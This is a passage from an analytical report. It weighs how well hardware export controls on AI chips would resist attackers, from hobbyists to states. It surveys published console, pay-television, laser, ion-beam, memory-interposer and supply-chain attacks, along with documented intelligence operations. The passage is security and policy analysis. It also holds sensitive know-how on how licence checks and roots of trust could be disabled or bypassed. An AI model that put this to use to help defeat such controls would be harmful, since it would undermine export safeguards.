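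The jury found that NDS was not responsible for the posting. It found NDS liable only for a single test, in which Tarnovsky tried a piracy method by receiving EchoStar's signal without permission. NDS had faced a possible bill of nearly $2 billion but owed less than $2,000 in damages. In *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the Ninth Circuit treated NDS as the winner and awarded it $17.9 million in legal fees. The dispute ended in January 2012, when the Supreme Court declined to hear EchoStar's appeal.

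The case therefore confirmed that NDS had the laboratory and staff to break a rival's card, but not that it had sabotaged the rival. NDS was a funded organisation in IBM's classification, and it had specialists, money and a recruited pirate, all of which a state could also have.

### The cases compared

| Case | Attacker | Motive | Means and effort | Weakness | Class break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
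| Xbox, 2002 | Graduate student | Curiosity | $50 circuit board, three weeks of spare time | Shared secret crossed the circuit board unencrypted | Yes |
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Hobbyist group, following a commercial USB device | Linux and homebrew for the group, sales for the firm | Software analysis and arithmetic, about a year of serious interest | A number in the signatures was not random | Yes |
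| Switch, 2018 | Hobbyists, then pirates | Research and homebrew, then profit | USB cable and a way to connect two pins, about a year after release | Boot ROM error | Yes, until Nintendo changed the chip |
| Xbox One, 2026 | Security researcher | Research | Voltage glitching, custom tools and millions of attempts, 12 years after release | Boot ROM vulnerable to glitches | Partly, since each console needs its own glitching |
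| HDCP, 2010 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Devices' secrets revealed the master table | Yes |
| Nvidia limiter, 2021–22 | Mining software developers and Lapsus$ | Profit and extortion | Software analysis and a network break-in, about 15 months to full speed | Flawed detection and Nvidia's own driver release | Yes |
| Canal+ card, 1999 | Disputed | Disputed | Laboratory machinery, according to Canal+ | Code could be read from the card | Yes |
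| EchoStar card, 2000 | Unknown poster, with separate work by NDS | Unknown for the poster | Reverse engineering by two NDS engineers, method of the poster unknown | Card open to reverse engineering | Yes |

### Biases in the public cases

A published attack shows that the easiest way into a device took no more resources than the attacker used, but not what the attacker could have done if that way had been closed. Huang never had to open the Xbox's chip, so his success is not evidence about whether the chip would have withstood a laboratory attack. On the PlayStation 3, as one Hacker News commenter remembers it, people struggled with the hypervisor for years before discovering that a USB attack on the games' operating system was much easier and unlocked the games anyway.

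Some attackers of consumer devices turn to harder methods when easier ones stop working. Team Xecuter moved from a USB exploit to glitching after Nintendo fixed the boot ROM. According to 3mdeb's account of Chen's talk, a group bought several consoles, stripped a chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to defeat its protection. The chip was probably not the Xbox One's processor, since Chen said the same year that nobody had cracked that console. The episode suggests that some people outside governments and large companies could carry out invasive attacks, though they usually had no need to.

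Secrecy distorts the evidence further. The details of NDS's work on EchoStar's card came out in a lawsuit that lasted more than five years, in which lawyers deposed about 81 witnesses and issued more than 110 subpoenas to third parties. In the District Court's *Permanent Injunction* (2008), the judge wrote that both sides had admitted testing pirate equipment on a competitor's signal and had indicated that the practice was pervasive in the industry. Without the lawsuit, most of this would probably have stayed private, and EchoStar could not have subjected a foreign intelligence service to the same process. Even a famous break may be impossible to attribute to a type of attacker, as the anonymous HDCP posting shows.

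How hard people try to break a device also depends on what they gain by breaking it. Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, compared 13 devices and found that better security generally meant a longer wait for the first hack. One exception, the GameCube, had weak security but lasted a year because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. Steil attributed the PlayStation 3's long survival to Sony letting owners run Linux on it, which left skilled hobbyists little reason to attack. Sony removed the option from a new model in September 2009, and the console was hacked about 12 months later, close to the time the Xbox 360 had lasted. A member of fail0verflow agreed on Slashdot that nobody competent had cared before Sony removed Linux.

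Steil admitted in his part of the Chaos Communication Congress talk that correlation is not causation, and readers of his article disputed his account of the hackers' motives. One reader said he had written such a hack and had really developed it for piracy. The same problem affects the Xbox One. Some Hacker News commenters think few people bothered to attack it, since most of its games also ran on PCs and Microsoft allowed homebrew. Another replied that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to attack the Xbox One and were "just outgunned". Both explanations could be partly true, and one console isn't enough to show how much each contributed.

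Attackers can justify spending more on AI chips than on consoles. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than $600, whereas a data-centre GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars. An attack that cost $5,000 per device would be useless to a console owner but attractive to someone with a warehouse of locked accelerators. Felix Domke, who worked on the Xbox 360 hack, wrote under Steil's article that he knew of no good example of a well-funded console hack. He thought this was because hacking depends on luck, so investors can't know what they will get. That uncertainty is less of a problem for a state, which can pay for ten attempts and accept that nine will fail.

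Weak defences bias the evidence in the other direction. Microsoft wanted the first Xbox in less than two years and built it from PC hardware (Steil 2005, *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*). Huang thought a proper signature check would probably not have fitted into the console's 512-byte program. After the EchoStar verdict, NDS said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to achieve "zero piracy" and blamed EchoStar's troubles on inadequate investment by EchoStar's card supplier (World Screen, *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims*). NDS had an obvious interest in that explanation, but many of the failures in the table were elementary mistakes. Designers who expected a state attack and had the budget to match could avoid many of them.

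### Conclusions that hold for states too

The cheap class breaks are the firmest part of the evidence. If a student can extract a shared secret for $50, so can a state, and correcting the record for secrecy or low stakes doesn't change that. A governed chip would be insecure against almost anyone if it sent a secret common to all such chips over an exposed connection, or if its boot ROM contained an error.

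Recovery would probably be harder for AI chips than it was for pay television. EchoStar replaced more than nine million cards for about $10 each, and its subscribers had good reason to install the new ones because they wanted to keep watching. The owner of a smuggled accelerator has no reason to send it back, and the root of trust is inside a very expensive chip. Consoles are a better comparison. In the Chaos Communication Congress talk, fail0verflow estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million Wii consoles before it fixed a flaw in the code that checks signatures. Nintendo issued nine updates in about three years, eight of them essentially to close security holes, but a million people still installed the group's homebrew software.

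The Lapsus$ break-in is also relevant to states, because the attackers targeted the manufacturer rather than the chip. Intelligence services also steal keys, and they have far more resources for such break-ins than a group of teenagers.

Consumer history is weak evidence that every locked device will eventually be broken, though it is often cited as proof. Nearly all the attacks in the table were class breaks, and none of the attackers is known to have opened thousands of chips one after another. The cases therefore provide no estimate of *m*, the cost per chip, for an invasive attack, which could be the only kind left to a state if a chip has no shared secrets or boot ROM errors. The Xbox One's long survival also does not prove that good design can keep a state out. Microsoft deliberately left the most expensive attacks out of its threat model, and there is no public evidence that anyone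 with a state's laboratories ever tried them on the console.

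## What laboratory experiments show about well-equipped attackers

The attacks that Microsoft left out of its threat model for the Xbox One use the same instruments that chipmakers use to find faults in their own products. Universities and commercial laboratories also have these instruments, and some have published their results. A state with a good laboratory can repeat a published experiment, so these results show the minimum that a state could do. They are less informative about AI accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues point out that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on the high-performance chips that train AI models, and most of the published attacks concern smaller or older chips.

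### From measuring power to cutting circuits

Researchers sort physical attacks by how far the attacker goes into the chip. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed. The attacker may work out a key from many measurements of the chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the data the chip is processing. Glitching the power supply, as Gaasedelen did with the Xbox One, is also non-invasive.

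A semi-invasive attack reaches the silicon but leaves the circuits intact. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, and most chips have no wiring on the back, so a laser can reach the transistors from behind. A strong pulse can change a stored bit. A weaker beam reflects slightly differently depending on the voltage where it lands, so the attacker can watch signals inside a working chip. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault attacks, the first laser attack used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, but caused only random faults. By 2016 researchers could change single bits on 45 nm chips, with some limitations.

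An invasive attack touches, cuts or rewires a chip's circuits. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a set of slides from the University of Cambridge, says such attacks have "almost unlimited capabilities" to extract information from a chip. They need expensive equipment, time and expertise, and they leave traces or destroy the device.

| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Typical equipment | Examples of cost |
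|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Measures power or emissions, or glitches the supply | Oscilloscope, glitching workstation | Up to €10,000 for a glitching workstation (ENISA) |
| Semi-invasive | Changes bits or watches signals with light | Laser, failure-analysis microscope | $38 for random faults (*SoK*), far more for precise work |
| Invasive | Probes, cuts or rewires circuits | Microprobes, electron microscope, focused ion beam | Over €200,000 for each high-end instrument (ENISA), less for anyone who rents time |

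### Reading secrets from inside a chip

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, the pay-television hacker who had worked for NDS, told the Black Hat security conference that he had defeated a security chip from the German company Infineon. Computer makers used it as a Trusted Platform Module, which protects a PC's keys and does much the same job as the root of trust in a governed chip. A mesh of microscopic wires covered the chip, and breaking a wire would disable it. Tarnovsky got past the mesh without triggering it and tapped the internal connection that carries unencrypted instructions, which let him read the keys and everything else the chip stored.

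Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010) reported that the project took Tarnovsky six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially, but that he could now get into another chip in six or seven hours. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) put the time at about nine months and the price of electron microscope time at $350 an hour. At that rate, each further chip would cost less than $2,500 in microscope time, even if he needed the microscope throughout. He told Wilson that most of the delay came from learning how to do it, and only a little from Infineon's defences.

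Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible. "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer," one of its vice presidents said in CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. That is a fair answer for the owner of a stolen laptop, but a weaker one for a government controlling exports, because the attacker may own thousands of the chips and can have the same staff attack each one.

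Tarnovsky bought chips for pennies apiece and ruined many of them. A team that destroyed 100 data-centre GPUs while practising, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, would lose $3 million. That is more than most university groups could spend on samples, but only 0.3% of the largest budget in RAND's levels. The lack of published invasive attacks on a type of chip may therefore reflect the price of samples more than the chip's resistance to attack.

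In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues in Berlin (2017) showed that an attacker doesn't always need to open anything. They attacked a 28 nm field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose customers configure its circuits after they buy it. The customer's design arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally. They aimed a laser at the back of the chip and read the decrypted design as it passed. They did not have to polish or otherwise prepare the silicon, and they estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days to do the optical analysis and work out the relevant parts of the hardware. Earlier work had used a circuit that the researchers had built themselves, so it was unclear whether the attack would work on a commercial product of unknown design.

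The expensive microscope later turned out to be unnecessary. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) reported a full break of the encryption on the same family of FPGAs, through a design flaw that the manufacturer could not correct in chips it had already sold. As with the consoles, an elaborate attack had succeeded on a device that could also be broken more cheaply.

An attacker who can read a chip's secrets threatens location reports more than operating licences, because the chip signs the reports with a secret key but only checks the licences. Petrie points out that a chip needs only a public key to check a licence, and that key is useless for forging one. Ansari worries that measuring power consumption could defeat the small checking circuits in Petrie's design, but in the main version those circuits hold no secret to reveal. To defeat a licence check of that kind, the attacker has to make the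 chip accept a bad licence or skip the check, by glitching the chip, altering its circuits or exploiting an error in its design.

### Cloning a fingerprint and mapping circuits

Physical unclonable functions, which give each chip its own key, are a common defense against key theft. One type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside most processors. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and the resulting pattern is the chip's fingerprint.

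In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) copied this type of fingerprint by editing a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam until its response was identical to the original's. Their target was a proof-of-concept implementation, so the experiment doesn't establish how hard a commercial product would be to copy. A state would seldom need a physical copy anyway, because an attacker who has read the fingerprint can usually calculate the key and use it on an ordinary computer.

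To alter a circuit, an attacker first has to find it. The usual way to map an unfamiliar chip is to strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it. X-rays can pass through all the layers at once. In 2017 Holler and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs an image from the way X-rays scatter. In *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, they reported resolving details down to 14.6 nm, including in a chip whose design they did not know. Although the title calls the method non-destructive, the sample had to be cut from a processor and was only about 10 micrometres across, several times thinner than a human hair, according to Robinson (2017), in *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*.

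By 2024 Aidukas and colleagues had improved the resolution to 4 nm and used it to image a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one hour, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*.

The method recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each is a cube with 4 nm sides, 40 hours cover about 130 cubic micrometres. The silicon of an H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so a layer 5 micrometres deep across all of it has a volume of about 4 billion cubic micrometres. By a rough calculation, imaging that layer would take some 3,600 years even at 130 cubic micrometres per hour, which is 40 times the speed of the experiment. A patch of 0.1 by 0.1 millimetres would take about 16 days at the faster speed, or 21 months at the speed of the experiment. X-rays are therefore useful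 to an attacker who already has a good idea of where the security circuits are. Related X-ray methods that show a larger area coarsely and then zoom in could help find those circuits.

X-ray sources of this quality are large, government-funded particle accelerators. University groups can apply for time on them, as the Swiss results show, but a hobbyist would find it hard to book several weeks to study an export-controlled GPU without explaining why.

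### Chips made at 4 nm and below

The H100 is made with TSMC's 4N process, and most of the circuits in the experiments are many times larger than the H100's. Designers of governed chips hope that smaller circuits will keep attackers out. They have good reason to expect this for optical attacks on ordinary logic, but little reason to expect it for attacks with ion beams.

Light can't separate two points that are much closer together than its wavelength. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) applies the standard formula to optical probing:

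*R* = 0.61 × *λ* / *NA*

Here *R* is the smallest distance the microscope can resolve, *λ* is the wavelength, and *NA* is the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a common laser (1,064 nm) and one of the best available lenses (*NA* of about 3), *R* is 216 nm. TSMC's densest memory cells at 5 nm, the generation to which 4N belongs, have an area of 0.021 square micrometres, so they would be about 145 nm wide if square. The beam would therefore cover more than one cell. In logic circuits it would often cover a cluster of gates. According to the paper, signals from such a cluster are very hard or impossible to interpret, and manufacturers can also use heavily doped silicon, which absorbs the infrared light.

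People made similar arguments about 28 nm, and Tajik and colleagues set out to refute them. Their optics resolved only about 1 micrometre, roughly 35 times the nominal size of the process. An attacker can follow a particular signal without seeing every transistor around it. Keys may also be stored in memory cells that are much larger than the process name suggests. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) included a 20 nm FPGA that kept a 256-bit key in cells measuring 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, which the designers had made large to limit current leakage. Each cell covers about 400 times the area of a 5 nm memory cell, and a laser can easily distinguish it from its neighbours. A governed chip that stored its secrets in such cells would gain little protection from its 4 nm logic.

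Public experiments have been slow to follow the industry to smaller circuits. *Chypnosis* (2025), which combines a drop in supply voltage with optical and electrical measurements, still used 28 nm chips. The researchers picked one board because it gave them access to the back of the silicon and a direct connection to the chip's power supply. Both are harder to reach on an H100, which sits under cooling equipment. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that physical attacks on systems running language models have mostly or entirely concerned ordinary processors. It calls attacks on systems built from several chips in one package "equally realistic", but this is a forecast.

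Ion-beam editing differs because chip designers need it themselves. When a new processor has a fault, they cut and reconnect wires on a sample to test a correction before they pay for new production masks. Petrie argues that chips below 7 nm have features too small for most common editing tools, which use a beam of gallium ions, and cites Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues (2016), in *Patterning in an Imperfect World*, on the limits of ion beams at 14 nm.

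Later work by Intel partly supports Petrie. In *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*, Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues wrote that circuit editing was losing sharpness and image quality on Intel's 10 nm and 7 nm processes. But they also reported editing Intel's 10 nm processors successfully with a beam of caesium ions, from a new source fitted to an older machine. Neon beams, another alternative to gallium, have cut trenches as narrow as 14 nm, according to *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023).

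Gallium has also lasted longer than Petrie's argument implies. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) says the company had used gallium to edit customers' 7 nm chips in hours, for hundreds or thousands of dollars. EAG was advertising a service and gave no success rate. But in the same year, Wong, Sidorov and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Dose Delivery of Low-Beam Energy STI Exposure on FinFET Devices*, used gallium to uncover working 7 nm circuitry with virtually no effect on its function. They came from the toolmaker Thermo Fisher and from Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip subsidiary. Thermo Fisher's *Meeting Current and Future Challenges on Advanced Circuit Edit Technologies* (Vaghayenegar, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2024) describes equipment and methods for 3 and 5 nm chips.

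An editor can also choose where to cut. The wires in a chip's upper layers are much wider than those next to the transistors, and a signal may be reachable at one point even if it is inaccessible everywhere else. EAG says it can work at any process node if it finds an area with enough room. In *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020), engineers cut in from the underside of the chip and removed half the area of a 12 nm driver circuit. The chip kept working, and its timing fault disappeared.

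These engineers had an advantage an attacker may lack. EAG normally steers the beam with the designer's layout files, which show what lies beneath the surface. Without the files, an attacker has to map the circuits first, which takes longer as the circuits shrink and the layers multiply. A state that has stolen the layout could work almost as the designer does. Small features therefore make espionage against the manufacturer more valuable, but do much less to stop an attacker who already has the files.

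Petrie's claim about common gallium tools is not enough reason to trust a governed chip against a state, which can buy less common tools. Petrie's better argument is that the attacker would need to make many edits, disabling most of the chip's thousands of licence-checking circuits without damaging the logic beside them. For a hypothetical chip with 10,000 such circuits, at one hour per edit, disabling just over half would take one ion beam about 208 days. This argument holds only if the circuits are independent, because an attacker could instead target any signal they all relied on.

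Newer chips may be harder to reach from the back, because some of the most advanced processes put the power wiring there, where it gets in the way of both light and ion beams. Vaghayenegar and colleagues list this among the new challenges for circuit editing. Chipmakers still need to repair their prototypes, so they have a strong reason to pay for tools that overcome it.

### Secrets that leave the processor

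Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 targeted confidential computing on server processors, which encrypts data in memory to hide it even from the machine's owner. All three placed a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and its memory. They needed no microscope, and the size of the transistors didn't matter.

*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes a device, built for less than $50, that redirected encrypted data in memory and defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. In *WireTap* (2025), Seto and colleagues recorded the memory traffic of an Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address to the same output, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover the key that the processor uses to prove what software it is running. Both attacks worked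 on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to the newer DDR5, again for less than $1,000.

*TEE.fail* is the most relevant to AI. With keys from the server's processor, the researchers could make work on an Nvidia GPU appear to run inside a protected environment when it did not. They did this without breaking into the GPU, by forging the processor's statement, which the remote party also trusted. Nvidia's location software, as Reuters first described it, used the GPU's confidential computing features, so the software's security could depend on which other components it relies on.

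Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable when a cloud company rents out servers that it owns and guards. But the owner of a governed chip could spend $1,000 on attacking it as easily as Huang spent $50 on attacking the first Xbox. The researchers were specialists, but their equipment was within a hobbyist's budget and they have published their methods.

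The remedy is also similar to the one for the Xbox. An AI accelerator's high-bandwidth memory sits inside the same package as the processor, where an attacker can't simply plug in an interposer. If the accelerator keeps its secrets in the package and doesn't rely on what the server reports, this type of attack doesn't apply, and the attacker has to go back to using lasers and ion beams.

### Changes hidden during manufacture

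A state that can influence the factory may not need to attack finished chips. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) described how to sabotage a circuit by changing only its dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. The change leaves some transistors permanently on or off, while the wiring and visible shapes stay the same.

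Becker and colleagues applied this sabotage to a design based on Intel's random number generator. The generator's output should have 2¹²⁸ possible values, but the sabotaged version could have as few as 2³², or about 4 billion, and would still pass the standard tests of randomness. Outsiders would not notice the change, but the saboteur could try every value on an ordinary computer. Petrie's off-switch uses random numbers to stop anyone from reusing an old licence, so the same change could weaken it, although Petrie also proposes versions that need no random numbers. Becker's team analysed the sabotaged design but did not manufacture it.

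In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) at the University of Michigan added one tiny circuit to an open-source processor and had the chip made. The circuit collected a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switched, and the charge leaked away when the wire was quiet. When a program made the wire switch often enough, the circuit changed one bit, which gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary test programs never triggered it. A similar circuit in a governed chip could turn off the licence check on command.

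Inspectors have a chance of finding such changes. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. The chips already existed, so one team altered the design files to create 40 small differences between the files and the chips. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the files. It found 37 of the 40 differences, and the three it missed were all on the 28 nm chip. Software also flagged about 500 other places by mistake, out of more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check.

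Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes, and the experiment suggests that this could work. But the only misses came on the smallest circuits, and an H100's circuits are several generations smaller still. Comparing a chip with its design files also would not catch a backdoor in the design itself. Nor would comparing shapes reveal Becker's change to the dopants, though *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish dopants with additional measurements.

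A state needs more than a good laboratory to carry out any of these attacks. To sabotage the H100's successors, China would need help from inside Nvidia, TSMC or one of their suppliers. A console pirate would have needed the same help, but could hardly have justified the effort.

### AI as an assistant to the attacker

Much of the work in these experiments is searching code for errors or images for circuits, and AI can now do part of it. O'Gara and colleagues note that machine learning has already helped attackers get past established defences against power measurement. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle* describes software that learned from laser measurements of a chip with a known key, then read keys from other chips of the same type. The researchers did not need to know the chip's layout, which would previously have taken a specialist a great deal of work to reconstruct.

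Microsoft's *Analyzing open-source bootloaders* (2025) describes an early use of AI to find firmware flaws. Bootloaders are the programs that start an operating system, and they perform some of the same signature checks as the firmware of a governed chip. Using Security Copilot, Microsoft's team found 20 previously unknown flaws in three widely used bootloaders and estimated that the AI had saved about a week. In August 2025, the finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, searched for flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The models of late 2026 are much better at programming than those used for either result.

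AI models that can find firmware flaws narrow the gap between amateurs and states mainly for inexpensive attacks. A firmware flaw can be a class break, and a few hundred dollars of computing can now partly replace the rare skill and months of patience once needed to find one. But an amateur still needs the code. The bootloaders Microsoft examined are open source, whereas the maker of a governed chip would probably keep its firmware encrypted. A state that had stolen the source code could run the same models on it and would gain at least as much as an amateur.

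AI helps an attacker less if they have no ion beam. It can help interpret the images, but a person still has to prepare the sample and operate the instrument. EAG stresses that a successful edit depends heavily on the operator's experience, for example in judging when the beam has cut through a layer. Small companies that rent instruments may benefit most from AI, because they can afford the instrument time but not the large staff of analysts that states already have.

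Chipmakers can use the same models, and they have the source code before anyone else, so they can search the boot ROM for errors while they can still change it. After the chip is on sale, the advantage shifts toward attackers, because the boot ROM is fixed while the models available to them keep improving. A governed chip sold in 2027 and still in use in 2032 would have to withstand attacks using five years of newer models that its designers could not test it against.

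## What is documented about states attacking hardware

A state that could repeat these experiments may still prefer an easier method. Leaked documents, declassified histories and a parliamentary inquiry describe how governments have attacked phones, SIM cards, typewriters and cipher machines. The governments wanted to read other people's secrets, so none of these operations is an exact precedent for unlocking AI chips, but they show which methods intelligence services chose when they had many options.

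### Laboratory work on Apple's processors

American research on the iPhone comes closest to an attack on a governed chip's root of trust. The Intercept (2015) published documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about a secret annual conference, the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree. The CIA had sponsored the conference since 2006, and government-funded researchers presented ways to defeat the security of commercial products there.

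Apple's processors contained two keys. One was unique to each device, and Apple kept no copy. The other, the Group ID, was the same in every device with the same type of processor, and Apple used it to encrypt the system software. At the 2011 conference, researchers presented two ways to extract the Group ID from the A4, the processor in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. The first was to measure the chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions while it encrypted data, and the second was to take the chip apart.

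With the Group ID, the CIA could have decrypted the start-up firmware of every A4 device and searched it for flaws. The researchers would still have needed to find a flaw to turn the key into a class break, because the Group ID only encrypts and can't be used to sign altered firmware (The Intercept corrected an early draft on this point). The 2011 document describes only what the key would allow "if successful", and the published documents don't show whether either method worked.

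The researchers were more confident about PCs. In 2010 they reported that they could extract the keys for BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, from Trusted Platform Modules. Tarnovsky announced his attack on the same type of chip that year, but he had to open the chip. The title of the government talk refers to power analysis, which can be done without opening the chip.

The Intercept also published budget figures for a US project called Analysis of Target Systems. The project had $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012, and it planned to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. An even split would be $700,000 and about four people per product, which is only level 3 on RAND's scale, the level of a well-known criminal group. The project presumably spent far more on its most important targets, and other agencies may have added to the work.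 Still, a state may put no more effort into a lower-priority product than a capable criminal group would.

The researchers borrowed from hobbyists too. A talk in 2010 about putting spyware on the iPhone examined the jailbreak methods that owners had published. The next year's abstract included a complaint that the intelligence agencies depended on a very small number of flaws, many of them public, which Apple eventually patched. In 2012 the researchers presented an altered version of Xcode, the program developers use to write iPhone apps, that could insert a back door into every app made with it. The Intercept could not establish how the agencies would have got developers to use it. Documents that WikiLeaks published later describe other CIA tools for iPhones and Macs. According to *WikiLeaks Says CIA Targeted iPhone Supply Chain Since 2008* (Reisinger, 2017), the claim about the supply chain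 is WikiLeaks' own.

### SIM card keys taken in transit

Each SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company has a copy so that its network can recognise the card and encrypt calls. The manufacturer puts the key on the card and sends the phone company a file with the keys for the whole batch. Anyone who intercepts the file gets the keys without touching a card.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, collected these files. GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010) describes how analysts searched intercepted emails for "Ki" (the key) near "IMSI" (the number that identifies a subscriber). Companies often sent the files with encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally with none. When GCHQ automated the search, one two-week trial found about 7,800 keys. According to The Intercept (February 2015), which published the document, another found 85,000 by monitoring six email addresses.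 The automated search also picked up a large batch from Somalia. GCHQ wasn't interested in the phone companies there and passed the batch to the NSA.

Ordinary precautions stopped some of this. The search found nothing for Pakistani networks, which were a priority, and GCHQ thought the networks might have started sending their keys more safely. SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 links between organisations and key traffic, and GCHQ suggested they might have adopted strong encryption.

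The Intercept reported a second, more serious operation against Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM manufacturer. GCHQ and the NSA had read its employees' emails to find people with access to the company's key systems. In one slide, GCHQ described planting malware on several of Gemalto's computers and wrote, "we believe we have their entire network".

Gemalto (2015) replied six days later that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened". In June 2010 it had caught someone spying on the office network at a French site, and in July someone had sent malware to one of its customers from fake Gemalto addresses. But Gemalto said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which were separate from the systems that held the keys, so they could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that it had never supplied four of the 12 phone companies on GCHQ's list, including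 the Somali one, and that stolen keys would expose calls only on the older 2G networks.

Gemalto had an interest in reassuring its customers, and six days is not long to rule out a break-in by two intelligence agencies almost five years earlier. However, GCHQ's document supports part of Gemalto's account, because the keys counted in it came from intercepted messages and mostly involved phone companies and equipment makers. The theft of keys in transit is thus much better documented than any theft from Gemalto's own systems.

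Gemalto also explained that the agencies went after the files because attacking many SIM cards remotely, one by one, is extremely difficult. Each card had a different key, which should have forced an attacker to break them one at a time, but the files reduced the cost per card (*m*) to almost nothing. A governed chip that signs location reports would have the same weakness if its manufacturer created the keys and kept a list of them. If each chip instead generated its own private key and revealed only the matching public key, there would be no list of private keys to steal.

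### Equipment altered before the owner received it

The NSA has also modified hardware on its way to customers. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article by a branch chief in the agency's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercept a shipment of routers or servers, take it to a secret location, install an implant, repack the boxes and send them on. One such device went to Syria's state telecommunications company. After several months it contacted the NSA, which found that the country's mobile network used the same equipment. The agency could then collect records of who had called whom and from where, and listen to some of the calls.

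The branch chief chose to describe a success, as one would expect, but was writing for colleagues who would have recognised an invented one. The Intercept (2014) described a related programme, TAREX, whose staff combined supply-chain work and hardware implants with human intelligence. Cisco, whose boxes appeared in photographs of the interceptions, began shipping some equipment to fake addresses, according to Schneier in *Entries Tagged "implants"*.

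The Soviet Union had similarly bugged American embassy typewriters. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official NSA history, describes how an allied government found a Soviet bug in its own embassy and warned the United States in 1983. The next year, in an operation called GUNMAN, the NSA replaced some ten tons of electronic equipment at the Moscow embassy and X-rayed the old equipment in Maryland. A technician noticed an extra coil in an IBM typewriter. Investigators found 16 bugged typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad, the earliest dating from 1976.

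In these typewriters, a set of metal arms turned a ball to the right letter. The Soviet engineers replaced six of the arms with ones that had magnets in their tips, and hid sensors in a metal bar nearby. The sensors detected which arms moved, and the implant encoded each letter in four bits. When it had stored eight characters, it sent them by radio in a short burst. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the listeners had to work out some letters from probability, but they got the text before anyone at the embassy could encrypt it.

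American inspectors had checked typewriters in 1978 and missed the bugs. They X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply, but the implants of the time ran on their own batteries. The Soviets could also switch the implants off by remote control during an inspection, and they hid the transmissions among those of their television stations. Maneki found no sign that an American had helped. Soviet intelligence probably installed the implants while the typewriters were in customs, a job that would have taken a skilled technician about half an hour per machine. Nobody could establish how much the Soviets had learned, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years.

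Maneki drew on interviews with the engineers, so the technical account is probably reliable, although its publisher is the agency whose success it describes. GUNMAN is most relevant to a treaty under which inspectors visit data centres. The Soviets changed devices that the other side owned and could inspect at any time, and they designed their implants to evade the other side's inspection methods. Inspectors found the bugs only after a tip, when they compared X-rays of each machine with images of unmodified ones. An inspector looking for altered AI chips would need similar reference images and enough time to use them.

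The NSA did better with the replacement equipment. It sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't reproduce, put microscopic marks on the staples and fitted the trailers with sensors that recorded when anyone opened the door. As far as the NSA knows, nobody tampered with the equipment. This is some evidence that tamper-evident packaging works for guarded shipments, but such packaging doesn't help against an owner who opens the box in private.

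### A manufacturer owned by intelligence services

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, reported that the two agencies and the NSA controlled the company's hiring and technology and weakened its machines to read customers' messages. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued it until 2018.

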